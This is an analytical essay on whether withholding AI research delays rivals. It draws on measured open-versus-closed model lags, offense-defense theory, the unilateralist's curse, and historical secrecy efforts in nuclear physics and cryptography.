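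CAISI's figure of eight months is more credible than DeepSeek's figure of two, because CAISI committed to its tests in advance, while DeepSeek could choose which results to report. But CAISI compared Chinese models with American ones, which is not quite the same as comparing open models with closed ones.

### Cyber skills

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured a narrower lag in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw or breaking weak encryption, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, matched closed models from four months earlier. AISI also tested whether models could carry out a whole attack on simulated company networks. On one network, where the attack required 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far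 as a closed model from almost seven months earlier. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

The lag of four to seven months was an improvement for open models, since AISI had measured six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025. AISI warned against drawing conclusions about other abilities from these tests. The warning seems justified, because lags differ a good deal between skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, for instance, reports that open models were about seven months behind at understanding photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture. AISI also said its result could not predict whether open models would match the large jumps Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

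In late September, Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits without human help, five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in presenting open models as dangerous. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, gives a longer lag for the same model on Epoch's cyber index. The two claims are compatible, since a model may be able to build complete exploits but do so less reliably than the first model that could.

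### Why the estimates move

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent figure, which is also among the shortest. For each open model, it counts the days between the release of the first public closed model with an equal or higher score and the release of the open model's weights. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because 29 days had passed without a better open model. An estimate for release day will therefore usually be shorter than Epoch's, which also averages over the days between releases. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind when it came out.

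Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, estimated in September that they lagged closed models by 4.4 months. It based this on the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured in human working time. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, Mozilla also calculated that this length was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones, which would close the gap fairly soon. Epoch's average lag, by contrast, had widened slightly from the three months it found for January 2023 to October 2025.

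These lags apply only to the few people who can run the best open models. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, and the configuration Mozilla lists needs at least 64 specialised processors. Someone with a single server has to use a smaller model, which is further behind.

Open models probably used to take longer to catch up with closed ones, but the change is hard to measure. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that open models took more than a year to match GPT-4. In 2024, Epoch estimated the lag at 5 to 22 months, depending on the task, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary*. Epoch later calculated an average lag of three months, but over much of the same period, so some of the apparent acceleration comes from a different method.

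### Scores, knowledge and chips

A laboratory's lag in scores can be longer or shorter than its lag in knowledge. A laboratory that understands a method but lacks the chips to use it will score lower than its knowledge would suggest. A laboratory that trains its model to imitate a rival's answers may match the rival's scores without learning how the rival achieved them. Release dates are also misleading because, as Raschka notes, laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

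The lag is harder to connect with publication because access to chips can also affect it. American export controls limit Chinese companies' access to the best processors, and most of the leading open models are Chinese. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* describes how the US government tightened its rules on Asian data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. Z.ai reportedly postponed releases because it had less access to chips. The article suggests that the lag, now three to six months, could grow to as much as nine. This is a projection, and Raschka's December figure of about three months does not yet support it. If the lag does grow, analysts will struggle to tell how much of the change is due to chips, because American companies have also become more secretive and harder to imitate.

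### How a result reaches a rival

A paper gives a rival the method and some evidence that it works, but the rival may not need that particular paper. Cottier describes a "diffusion cascade", in which published datasets, smaller models and software tools make it easier to build a large model that nobody has published. A company will probably achieve little by withholding one paper if everyone else keeps publishing the surrounding work.

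A rival that downloads open weights gets a model's abilities, but not the knowledge of how to produce them. After Meta released OPT-175B, Cottier estimated that more groups had obtained a GPT-3-like model by downloading one than by building one. The lag is then the time the developer waits before releasing the weights. The research firm RedMonk finds that these waits are getting longer and the reasons for them have shifted from safety checks to commercial judgment, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*.

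A company can also train on a rival's outputs, a technique called distillation. It sends the rival's model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers, and similar reasoning if the rival's is visible. This requires access to the rival's product but not a published paper. In late July 2026, less than a week after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, the White House stepped up its accusations that Chinese companies were doing this illicitly and hinted at sanctions. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that their progress came from distillation. @IT adds that American developers complain of terms of service violations rather than copyright infringement, because the law on models is unsettled.

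Test results offer some indirect evidence. AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 and found it far worse than the best American models at attacking software, though better than any earlier open model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason. This is plausible because distillation trains a model only on its teacher's answers, and closed models refuse many requests for exploits. But Moonshot may simply have trained Kimi K3 less on such work.

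Developers of closed models have responded by hiding their models' reasoning, and in October Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation. These measures may slow imitators more than withholding papers does, since imitators can still train on the outputs of a model that a company sells, even if it keeps the method secret.

Staff who change employers take their tacit knowledge with them, as Gavin Kenneally did when he moved from university research on legged robots to Ghost Robotics. The evidence for AI is indirect. Cottier estimates that about four experienced people with $10 million could have replicated GPT-3, which implies that a few hires could have enabled a well-funded company to do it. His figures cover the skill a team needed, but not where its members had learned it.

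Cottier left out theft and leaks because they did not seem to have played a part by 2022. Leaving them out would be harder to justify now. In July 2026, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). Their testimony is a reason to take spying at AI laboratories seriously, but it does not measure how quickly stolen methods come into use. A successful theft would look like any other rapid catch-up in Epoch's or Raschka's figures.

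Finally, a rival may make the same discovery independently. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that reasons at length before it answers, without publishing the full method. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1, the first really capable open model of this kind, and described how it had trained the model. DeepSeek probably worked out much of the method on its own, but it already knew that such a model was possible and could study OpenAI's public statements. A purely independent discovery would require a group that had not heard of the original result, which is unlikely because companies publicize the models they sell.

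### What withholding a paper could buy

Suppose a result would reach a rival in four months through a paper, six months through a leak and nine months through rediscovery. The rival gets it by the fastest available route, so it waits four months if the paper is published and six if it is withheld. Withholding the paper therefore delays the rival by two months, not the five months between publication and rediscovery.

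| The rival's other ways to get the result | Wait with the paper | Wait without it | Delay bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak at 6 months, rediscovery at 9 | 4 months | 6 months | 2 months |
| The same, plus training on outputs at 5 | 4 months | 5 months | 1 month |
| Leak at 3 months, rediscovery at 9 | 3 months | 3 months | None |
| Rediscovery at 9 months, no leak | 4 months | 9 months | 5 months |
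| Even chance of a leak at 6 months, otherwise rediscovery at 9 | 4 months | 7.5 months on average | 3.5 months on average |

The fourth row applies to a rival without spies or contacts inside the laboratory, so secrecy delays such a rival longer than a well-connected one. Defenders may or may not make good use of the extra time.

The calculation assumes that closing one channel does not change how long the others take, but in practice it often would. A rival that cannot read the method has more reason to steal it or to hire someone who knows it. If that brought the leak forward from six months to five, withholding the paper would delay the rival by only one month. Keeping the whole result secret, however, can slow the other channels, because rivals then do not know what to steal or that rediscovery is worth attempting.

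Nobody can check such a calculation directly, because nobody can observe the same result both published and withheld. Cottier estimated what would have happened if OpenAI had not published the GPT-3 paper and its earlier work on how performance improves with scale. He thought another group would have made an equivalent discovery after about six months, with a 90 percent range of one to 18 months. Secrecy would have achieved almost nothing if it delayed rivals by only one month, but an 18-month delay would have been longer than any lag that analysts measured in 2026.

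## When publishing helps attackers more than defenders: the theory

Withholding a result for a few months helps only if defenders use that time better than attackers would have used the paper. Researchers have little direct evidence about this, so they argue mostly from theory. Theory can show which facts matter and what they imply, but researchers still need evidence to establish those facts.

### What each side already knows

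In February 2019 OpenAI delayed releasing the weights of its larger GPT-2 language models because people might use them to mass-produce fake reviews and news. Both OpenAI and its critics borrowed their arguments from computer security, where the software's maker usually hears of a flaw first. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) doubted that AI research works the same way and listed questions for comparing fields. They considered only deliberate misuse and left out the ordinary benefits of science, such as economic growth, so a paper can do badly on their questions and still be worth publishing.

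Shevlane and Dafoe first ask whether attackers would have had the knowledge anyway, which they call counterfactual possession. Attackers might discover it themselves or learn it from each other. They might also read it in another group's paper, but Shevlane and Dafoe exclude this possibility. They want researchers to ask what decision they would like the whole field to make, because otherwise every group could excuse publishing by saying that others would do it anyway. This exclusion is a moral choice rather than a finding, and it makes their test stricter than an estimate of how long withholding a paper would delay attackers. A laboratory that wants to know what withholding its own work would achieve still has to consider whether a rival will soon publish the same method.

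Next they ask how well attackers can absorb and apply the knowledge. Attackers have to come across the paper, understand it and obtain whatever else the attack requires. Knowledge meant for defence can also help them, since a forger can learn what to avoid from the design of a system for spotting forgeries.

Publication therefore most helps people in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", who can use the knowledge but could not have discovered it. Suppose 1,000 people would like to misuse a result. If 50 could have discovered it themselves and 700 could not use it even with the paper, publication helps the other 250. If the authors also release code that 400 of the 700 can run, it helps 650. Releasing a model's weights mainly helps people who cannot afford to train it. AI agents probably widen the zone, because they can turn some papers into working code for people who couldn't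 do it themselves. If agents also become good at making discoveries, they will shrink the zone by letting more people find results without the paper.

The same two questions apply to defenders. A paper may give them an idea for a defence or alert them to a danger, but the alert is useless if everybody already knows the danger. The benefit to defenders also depends on how many more people will work on a fix because of the paper, whether an effective fix exists, and how hard it is to spread.

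Even when a fix exists, it can be very hard to spread. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. Owners could protect themselves reliably only by giving up master keys, which meant changing locks building by building. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, but he came from computer security, where people expect disclosure. Other dangers have hardly any fix. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that a centrifuge design helps a country make a nuclear bomb but does not help its neighbour build a better bunker.

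### A software flaw, a training method and a brain result

The table applies these questions to three kinds of result. The first column closely follows Shevlane and Dafoe. The second extends their reasoning about AI research in general to a method that, say, halves the computing needed to train a language model. They give no neuroscience example, so the third applies their questions to an imagined finding about how mice learn new skills without forgetting old ones.

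| Question | Software flaw | Better training method | Brain result that could improve AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would attackers have it anyway? | Often, because flaws are fairly easy to find | Some states might, but small groups probably would not | Very unlikely, unless they run neuroscience laboratories |
| What else do they need? | Very little, if exploit code is available | Computers, data and engineers | Years of engineering, then the same things |
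| Is there a fix? | Usually, within weeks | Only for particular misuses | There is no attack to fix yet |
| Does the fix spread easily? | Yes, through automatic updates | Often not, if people have to change their habits | Not applicable |

These answers favour disclosing software flaws, at least once the maker has had time to prepare a fix. That conclusion depends on users installing the fix before attackers write an exploit. Mythos Preview's success with known Firefox flaws suggests that attackers may need less time to write one than they did in 2020, although the model also helped defenders.

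A training method has no single weakness that somebody can repair. One person may use it for a medical chatbot and another for a program that imitates voices. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a case in which criminals used artificial speech to impersonate a company's chief executive on the phone. The attack worked because people recognise each other by voice, a habit too useful to give up. A detector might catch such calls, but it would have to monitor everyone's calls and would sometimes flag real people. Attackers can also learn to evade detectors. "Defending Against Neural Fake News", which introduced Grover, a model that writes fake news articles, found that articles that had passed its detector were harder to detect afterwards unless the detector was trained on many of them.

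Large companies are often the main defenders, and their researchers might well have found a published method themselves. The paper then gives them little, while a small group of criminals may gain a lot from it. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than disclosing software flaws does. They did not count cases, and their conclusion rests on the assumption that AI misuse mostly exploits social habits, which are hard to change. That was reasonable in 2020, but AI is now also used to attack software, where repairs work much better, so the assumption applies to a smaller share of AI misuse than it did then.

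Publishing the mouse result would probably have almost no direct effect on security, good or bad. Hubel and Wiesel's findings took decades to reach AI, and the first people able to use a new finding would be at well-equipped AI laboratories. Doctors who study memory loss might benefit much sooner. The effect on security would be larger if AI engineers were already stuck on exactly this problem and could learn from the paper which design to try, because the finding would then work much like a training method.

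The framework is least useful for brain research. People who worry about this research mostly fear that it will speed up AI in general, which the framework leaves out because it is not direct misuse by an attacker.

### Openness now and later

The philosopher Nick Bostrom considered these wider effects in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He used "openness" mainly to mean releasing code promptly and publishing freely about methods. He expected more openness to be good in the short term, because people can copy software and ideas at almost no cost. But he expected the gain to be small, because so much was already public.

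Over a somewhat longer period, companies might invest less in research that rivals could copy. They would still have some reasons to invest, because good researchers prefer employers who let them publish, copying takes time, and a company can give away its software and sell advice about it. Bostrom therefore found it unclear whether a rule that forced every company to be more open would speed up AI. A single laboratory that chose to be more open probably would speed it up, especially through theoretical work. He judged faster progress in this period beneficial overall, but based that mostly on how earlier technologies had turned out.

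His long-term analysis is less favourable. It concerns systems as capable as people or far more so. These raise two problems: making them do what their designers intend, and ensuring that whoever controls them uses them for the common good. If everyone has the same algorithms, competitors differ only in computing power and data, so the leader's advantage shrinks.

Bostrom imagines a safety measure that takes six months to design and test after the rest of the system works. A laboratory with a nine-month lead could do this work and still finish three months ahead. If publication had cut its lead to four months, it would finish two months behind a rival that skipped the work. A safety measure that makes the system slower or less capable also puts a laboratory at a disadvantage against a rival that skips it. The lags analysts measured between open and closed models in 2026 were mostly three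 to eight months, close to the six months in Bostrom's example.

The arithmetic is sound, but it assumes that some safety work has to come last, that this work takes a long time, and that at least one serious rival will skip it. If laboratories can do most of the safety work in advance, or cannot sell a system without it, a short lead does less harm.

Bostrom's advice depends on what a laboratory would be open about. He favours sharing safety techniques, as long as they do not reveal too much else, and sharing an organisation's goals and how it is run. He thinks openness about capabilities has mixed effects, because it helps society prepare but may intensify the race. For code and scientific methods, a laboratory might gain the benefits of openness early and avoid the risks later by publishing at first and stopping when systems become dangerous. But a laboratory that reserves the right to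 stop cannot credibly promise to share the benefits, which was one of the main reasons for being open. OpenAI, which Bostrom described as having openness built into its brand, now keeps the weights of its leading models to itself.

The answer also depends on values. Almost 1 percent of the world's population dies each year, so someone who cares mainly about people alive today has a strong reason to want medical and economic benefits soon. Someone who gives future generations equal weight would wait longer for those benefits if doing so slightly reduced the risk of human extinction.

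### Information hazards

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information that could cause harm, or enable somebody to cause it, spreads or might spread. Detailed data can be hazardous, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. A general idea, such as using nuclear fission to make a bomb, can also be hazardous because a capable team can work out the details. Drawing attention to information can make it more dangerous even if it is already well known. For example, if a government publishes a careful ranking of its own weaknesses, its enemies can skip a long search for them.

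A laboratory that announces a new ability but withholds the code removes the hazard from the data but not from the idea. The idea may be more useful than the data to a rich rival, as it probably was with GPT-3. Secrecy can also help attackers, because an adversary who notices someone trying to hide an idea may infer that it is valuable and look harder for it.

A country with a large technological lead may gain little by extending it. Bostrom suggests that secrets could leak faster as the gap widens, for example if no country can keep more than about one generation of weapons secret. More research would then push both countries towards more destructive weapons without lengthening the lead. He gives no measured rate of leakage. His paper lists ways in which information can do harm but does not weigh them against its benefits, so a result it would class as an information hazard may still be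 worth publishing.

### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose 20 groups have independently obtained a result that would do more harm than good if published. All of them want to act for the common good, but each has a 5 percent chance of misjudging the result and publishing it. Each group stays silent with probability 0.95, so all of them do so with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. The chance that at least one publishes is therefore about 64 percent. In general, for *n* groups that each publish with probability *p*, it is

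1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem after the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder may overpay because she is the one who most overestimated the item's value. Similarly, the group that publishes is likely to be the one that most overestimated the benefits. Each group's own random mistakes are enough to cause this, even if no group is selfish or biased. Armstrong (2016) also starts from the winner's curse in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*.

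The formula shows why voluntary restraint is fragile. Suppose some of the 20 groups promise never to publish the result and keep their promise.

| Groups still deciding for themselves | Chance that at least one publishes |
|---|---|
| 20 | 64 percent |
| 10 | 40 percent |
| 5 | 23 percent |
| 1 | 5 percent |

Even if three-quarters of the 20 groups commit, the result still gets out almost a quarter of the time. If all 20 kept deciding alone, each could err only about once in 390 cases to keep the overall chance of release at 5 percent. A promise by the largest laboratories therefore achieves little if many other groups can obtain the same result. The number of such groups usually grows as those that were months behind catch up.

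The assumptions behind this calculation are rarely quite true. Laboratories read the same papers and hire from the same universities, so they may well make the same mistakes. If all 20 always made the same judgment, the chance of publication would be only 5 percent. If they did so half the time and judged independently the other half, it would be about 35 percent. Shared habits can also make publication more likely, because a field that rewards it raises *p* for everyone. Laboratories influence each other too, and one may publish because it expects another to do so first.

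For the same average *p*, a leak is more likely when some groups are more likely to publish than others. If 19 groups would never publish and one certainly would, the average is still 5 percent, but the result always gets out. The 64 percent figure is therefore only an illustration, and anyone applying the formula most needs to know about the groups keenest to publish.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which a group in this position becomes less willing to act alone. It could demand stronger evidence of benefit as the number of other groups rises, which works even if the groups never communicate, or it could defer to an existing institution or a majority vote. In one of their examples, five groups consider a result whose true harm equals the typical size of their errors in estimating it. If each acts alone, at least one will publish about 58 percent of the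 time. If they vote and follow the outcome, a majority will wrongly favour publication only about 3 percent of the time, again assuming independent errors.

To vote on whether to publish a result, the groups must find each other and describe it, and describing it may itself be the dangerous step. Rules that give everyone a veto cause the opposite problem by blocking too many good papers. If five reviewers can each block a paper, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly blocking a good one, they will block about 23 percent of good papers.

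*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply to the paper, argues that people who acted alone have usually done good. It relies on an admission by Bostrom and colleagues that their principle does not clearly pass a test against history. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with the same access would presumably have opposed it. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies had so many other pressures to conform that some excess of independent action was useful. Those pressures may be weaker now that scientists win prizes for being first. Both arguments depend on selected cases, and neither shows how often a lone publisher of dangerous research turned out to be right.

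### How long controls last

Withholding a method keeps the cost of acquiring a capability from falling, but only for a while. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for RAND, models how controls on dangerous AI become less effective over time. It assumes that each actor weighs a capability's value to them against its cost, and that once somebody has demonstrated the capability, the cost falls as hardware improves, algorithms become more efficient and knowledge spreads. More and more actors then find the capability worth acquiring. Those in charge of the controls will tolerate access by only some of these actors and have to stop or monitor the rest, which may eventually take more work than they can sustain.

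Sytsma concludes that control fails only when three conditions hold at once, and that policy can influence two of them. An example with invented numbers shows how the model works. Suppose ten actors want a capability at today's price, and the authorities tolerate all ten. The price halves each year, and each halving doubles the number of actors who want it. Keeping each additional actor away costs $1 million a year, and the authorities can spend $50 million. They need $10 million after one year, $30 million after two and $70 million after three, which is more than they can spend.

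Export controls that doubled the price throughout would delay the failure by one year, as would halving the cost of stopping each actor. An enforcement method that cost $40 million no matter how many actors it covered would not fail in this example, which is why Sytsma recommends investing in methods whose costs grow slowly. In the example, policy can change acquisition prices and enforcement costs, but a single government can do little about worldwide progress in chips and algorithms.

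The model supports the general claim that controls can weaken even if nobody changes them. Estimating how many years a particular control will last would require measurements of costs and demand. The model also assumes that actors respond to price, so it applies less well to a wealthy state that wants a capability at almost any price. Sytsma mainly advises using the time before controls weaken to work on defences further along the route to harm, and on the other inputs an attacker needs. For example, explosives may remain scarce for somebody who wants to bomb a building with a drone long after the navigation software has become free.

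### What secrecy costs

Secrecy removes some outside checks. Bostrom argues that developers can deceive themselves about a system's safety more easily than about its abilities, because they get constant feedback on what it can do. Outsiders are less likely to share the laboratory's optimism, and may care more about the public interest. The usual reply is that a laboratory can let selected experts examine a system without publishing how the system was built. That would preserve much of the benefit if the experts were independent, but a laboratory that chooses its own critics may choose mild ones.

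A second objection is that secrecy concentrates power. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, reported that many people feared a few developers would create general AI and determine its values. Whittlestone and Ovadya reply that established procedures for deciding what to publish, if they had some legitimacy, could substantially reduce this danger and make it harder for a company to present commercial secrecy as caution. Openness may also do little to spread power. Bostrom points out that when everybody has the algorithms, the advantage goes to whoever has the most computers, usually governments and rich companies. Small groups would benefit only if the last thing needed to build general AI were an idea rather than a larger data centre.

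Secrecy can also slow the research that would make AI safer. The principle of differential technological development is to speed up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, so that the protective ones arrive first. Suppose a dangerous capability is five years away and the safeguard against it is six. If secrecy slows all research by a fifth, they will take 6.25 and 7.5 years. The period without a safeguard then grows from 12 months to 15, so withholding all research can be worse than withholding none. If secrecy slows only the dangerous research, the safeguard arrives three months before the capability.

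It is hard to know which of these cases is realistic. Bostrom expects safety researchers to publish a lot anyway, so more openness across AI would speed up capabilities research more than safety research. But he also thinks outsiders may contribute more to safety than to performance, which would make openness more useful for safety. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that researchers prepare defensive tools and release those first. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* applies this principle without restricting any papers, by urging governments to accelerate technologies for verifying international agreements and for helping society recover from disruption caused by AI. Such work is fairly easy to recognise as protective, but research on how models work is harder to classify because the same understanding can make a model safer or more capable.

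The remaining objection is that secrecy makes research harder to oversee. CSET's maps of Chinese research depend on published papers, and so would any watchboard built on those maps. If laboratories stopped publishing as their work became more dangerous, outsiders would lose sight of it when oversight mattered most. Shevlane and Dafoe acknowledge that openness gives outsiders some view of the projects inside laboratories, which they need to hold the laboratories accountable.

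Bostrom answers that overseers mainly need to know about capabilities and plans, which a laboratory can disclose without its code or methods. A regulator could receive test results, the amount of computing used and a description of the next project. This would help her prepare, but she would have to trust the laboratory unless she could inspect it. Without knowing the method, she would also find it harder to judge how many other groups could soon reach the same capabilities.

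A government can empower its regulator to demand private reports from domestic laboratories, but not from laboratories in a rival country. A published paper reaches both governments, as well as journalists and small institutes with no legal powers. But papers often appear after a delay, such as the year's delay for DeepMind's paper on Gopher.

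## What nuclear physics, cryptography and biology show about withholding research

Physicists, cryptographers and biologists all tried to hold back research long before anyone suggested it for AI. Their letters, cables, committee reports and official policies often show who agreed to keep quiet, who refused and what happened next. It is much harder to tell what would have happened if they had chosen differently.

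### Szilard's appeal and the French refusal

In 1933 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction, in which one particle strikes a nucleus and releases two more, which go on to strike others. Weart describes what followed in *Scientists with a secret*, a 1976 history based on the participants' papers and on interviews. In 1935 Szilard proposed that scientists share dangerous results only with nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Leading British physicists found the idea of secrecy alien. They also thought his reaction wouldn't work, and they were right about the versions he had in mind at the time.

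The discovery of uranium fission in December 1938 made the question urgent, because a chain reaction would be possible if each splitting nucleus released enough neutrons to split others. On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose group in Paris was working on this. In his reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalled telling Joliot-Curie that nobody should publish if fission released neutrons. According to Weart, the letter said only that some physicists in New York were considering this, and that Szilard would cable if they agreed on anything. Two days later Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, also wrote to Joliot-Curie about fission but did not mention secrecy. No cable came for weeks, and in mid-March Joliot-Curie's group reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

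Fermi, Szilard and their colleagues at Columbia had found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. Three days later Szilard and Edward Teller argued for secrecy. Fermi disliked the idea but went along with the majority and asked the journal to delay publication. On 31 March their friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a plan. Laboratories would still send papers to journals, which would record the date but not print them, and physicists in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists, a rival group in Washington and the editor of the *Physical Review* agreed to help.

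In early April, Joliot-Curie refused to withhold his group's results. He believed in open science, and his group thought nuclear power was much closer than a bomb. They worried that they would lose credit, and the money that came with it, if anyone broke the agreement. As far as they knew, the plan came from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group, not from Fermi. They also doubted that manuscripts passing between four countries would stay out of Germany. On 22 April they published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but their estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Physicists in Britain and Germany soon warned their governments.

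Weart thinks that Szilard nearly succeeded. Only the groups in Paris and New York had done this difficult experiment, so an agreement might have kept the neutron count out of print for some months. The secret could hardly have lasted much longer, because German chemists had discovered fission themselves and any well-equipped laboratory could count the neutrons.

### Breit's committee

American physicists kept publishing about fission after war broke out in Europe. When Szilard asked the government to act, an admiral at a meeting in April 1940 suggested that the scientists censor themselves. Szilard had already withheld his own calculations for a nuclear reactor, and he persuaded a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, to hold back his thesis. He also suggested paying young physicists who withheld their work, since they had not yet made their names.

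Anderson and Fermi had meanwhile measured how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them, and they found that carbon was suitable. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep this secret, but agreed when a senior colleague asked. In Germany, Walther Bothe later measured an absorption more than twice as high. The German project gave up on carbon and turned to heavy water, which it never had enough of. Weart writes that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

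This is probably the best evidence in these histories that withholding a single number can hold back a rival. But withholding it worked only because Bothe's measurement was wrong. A more careful experiment would have given the Germans the same number, and they would still have needed far more money and industrial plant to build a bomb.

In June 1940 two physicists at Berkeley published the first step towards making plutonium, without realising that it had anything to do with bombs. Scientists as far away as Britain protested against the publication. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin chaired a new subcommittee on uranium publications at the National Research Council. He then wrote to journal editors on his own initiative, asking them to send him any paper on fission before printing it. His committee read the papers by post, cleared harmless ones for publication, and passed sensitive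 ones to a limited number of researchers. Breit expected to publish the sensitive papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of their authors' public spirit.

Within weeks the arrangement covered all American fission research, with no government involvement. It succeeded partly because Breit had the backing of a respectable institution and a way to protect authors' credit, both of which the French had thought Szilard's plan lacked. The war mattered more, because German troops were by then pursuing a defeated French army. Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier. The government later took over the secrecy. *Physical Review* published the discovery of plutonium only several months after the bombing of Nagasaki, according to *When Scientific Publishing was Withheld*, karvind's Slashdot post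 about an article in *Physical Review Focus*.

### What Flyorov noticed

Georgy Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak reported in the *Physical Review* in 1940 that uranium nuclei sometimes split without any neutron striking them. The bookseller JF Ptak Science Books says the paper was of direct interest to hundreds of nuclear physicists. In early 1942 Flyorov, by then a lieutenant in the Soviet air force, looked through foreign journals in a library in Voronezh for responses to the paper and found none. The best-known American researchers had also stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that the United States was secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

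It was a good inference because every leading physicist was very unlikely to have lost interest in the field's most exciting subject at once, even if a lack of replies to one paper could simply mean that nobody was interested. University physicists in 1940 also had almost no commercial reason to keep quiet. To prevent the inference, a censor would have had to keep fission papers appearing at a normal-looking rate.

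The letter's influence is harder to judge. Soviet spies had reported on British bomb research in the autumn of 1941, so Stalin's government had already been warned when it restarted uranium research in September 1942. Flyorov could infer from the missing papers that a project existed, but not how to build a bomb. The Soviet Union learned much about how to build one from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist inside the British and American projects, and rules about journals could not have stopped him from passing on what he knew.

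### The NSA and academic cryptographers

The US National Security Agency (NSA) breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. Until the 1970s it had little competition from universities. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets two people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT found a practical way to do it.

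The NSA's worries about open research were reasonable. Wallerstein (1982) explains in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* that such research could give foreign governments codes that the NSA could not break, or show those governments that their existing codes were weak. Code machines also stayed in use for decades, some since shortly after the Second World War, so a new theory could make old equipment insecure. But too much secrecy would have left banks and businesses without the good encryption they needed to prevent fraud.

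The first attempts to restrict cryptography research were clumsy. In 1977 an NSA employee, writing from his home address, warned an engineering society that a planned symposium might break arms export law. The NSA's director denied that the agency was behind the letter. The symposium went ahead, with professors presenting some of their students' papers so that the universities would defend the speakers in court. The Patent Office also imposed secrecy orders on an encryption device by George Davida of the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee and on a cheap voice scrambler. Davida faced two years in prison if he disclosed his device. After protests, the government lifted both orders in 1978.

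In 1980 the NSA tried to influence research through funding. It told the National Science Foundation (NSF), a civilian body, that publishing the results of projects proposed by Adleman and Rivest would seriously harm national security, and offered to discuss funding them itself. The NSF funded both projects, but added a condition to Adleman's grant giving the government up to 60 days to review any results that might need classification. MIT objected to the same wording for Rivest, partly because it already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment.

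That year the American Council on Education set up the Public Cryptography Study Group, with nine members including the NSA's general counsel. The group rejected compulsory review and proposed a voluntary trial. Authors would send a manuscript to the NSA and to a journal at the same time. The agency would return it promptly and explain, as far as it could, any changes it wanted. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five. Neither authors nor journals had to take part or accept the agency's changes. Davida, a member, dissented because he feared voluntary review would lead to compulsory review. In *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency*, Landau presented the agreement as the end of mathematicians' freedom from such restraint.

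By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers, found two sensitive and settled both cases with their authors. It was still dissatisfied because copies could circulate during its review, and it feared that a "blockbuster" paper would slip through as more people entered the field. In a sense this had already happened, because the papers on public-key cryptography came out before the review scheme existed.

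The scheme seems to have faded without a formal decision to end it. It depended on goodwill among a few dozen researchers who mostly knew each other and published fewer than 100 papers a year. The field then grew, companies began selling encryption, and cryptographers abroad had no reason to consult an American agency. In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a set of ciphers by its researcher Ralph Merkle, and the company complied, but a reviewer gave a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it online. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) describes continuing conflict over review clauses in research contracts and over export rules applied to talks at scientific meetings. The export rules outlasted the voluntary scheme, though court cases about publishing code later weakened them.

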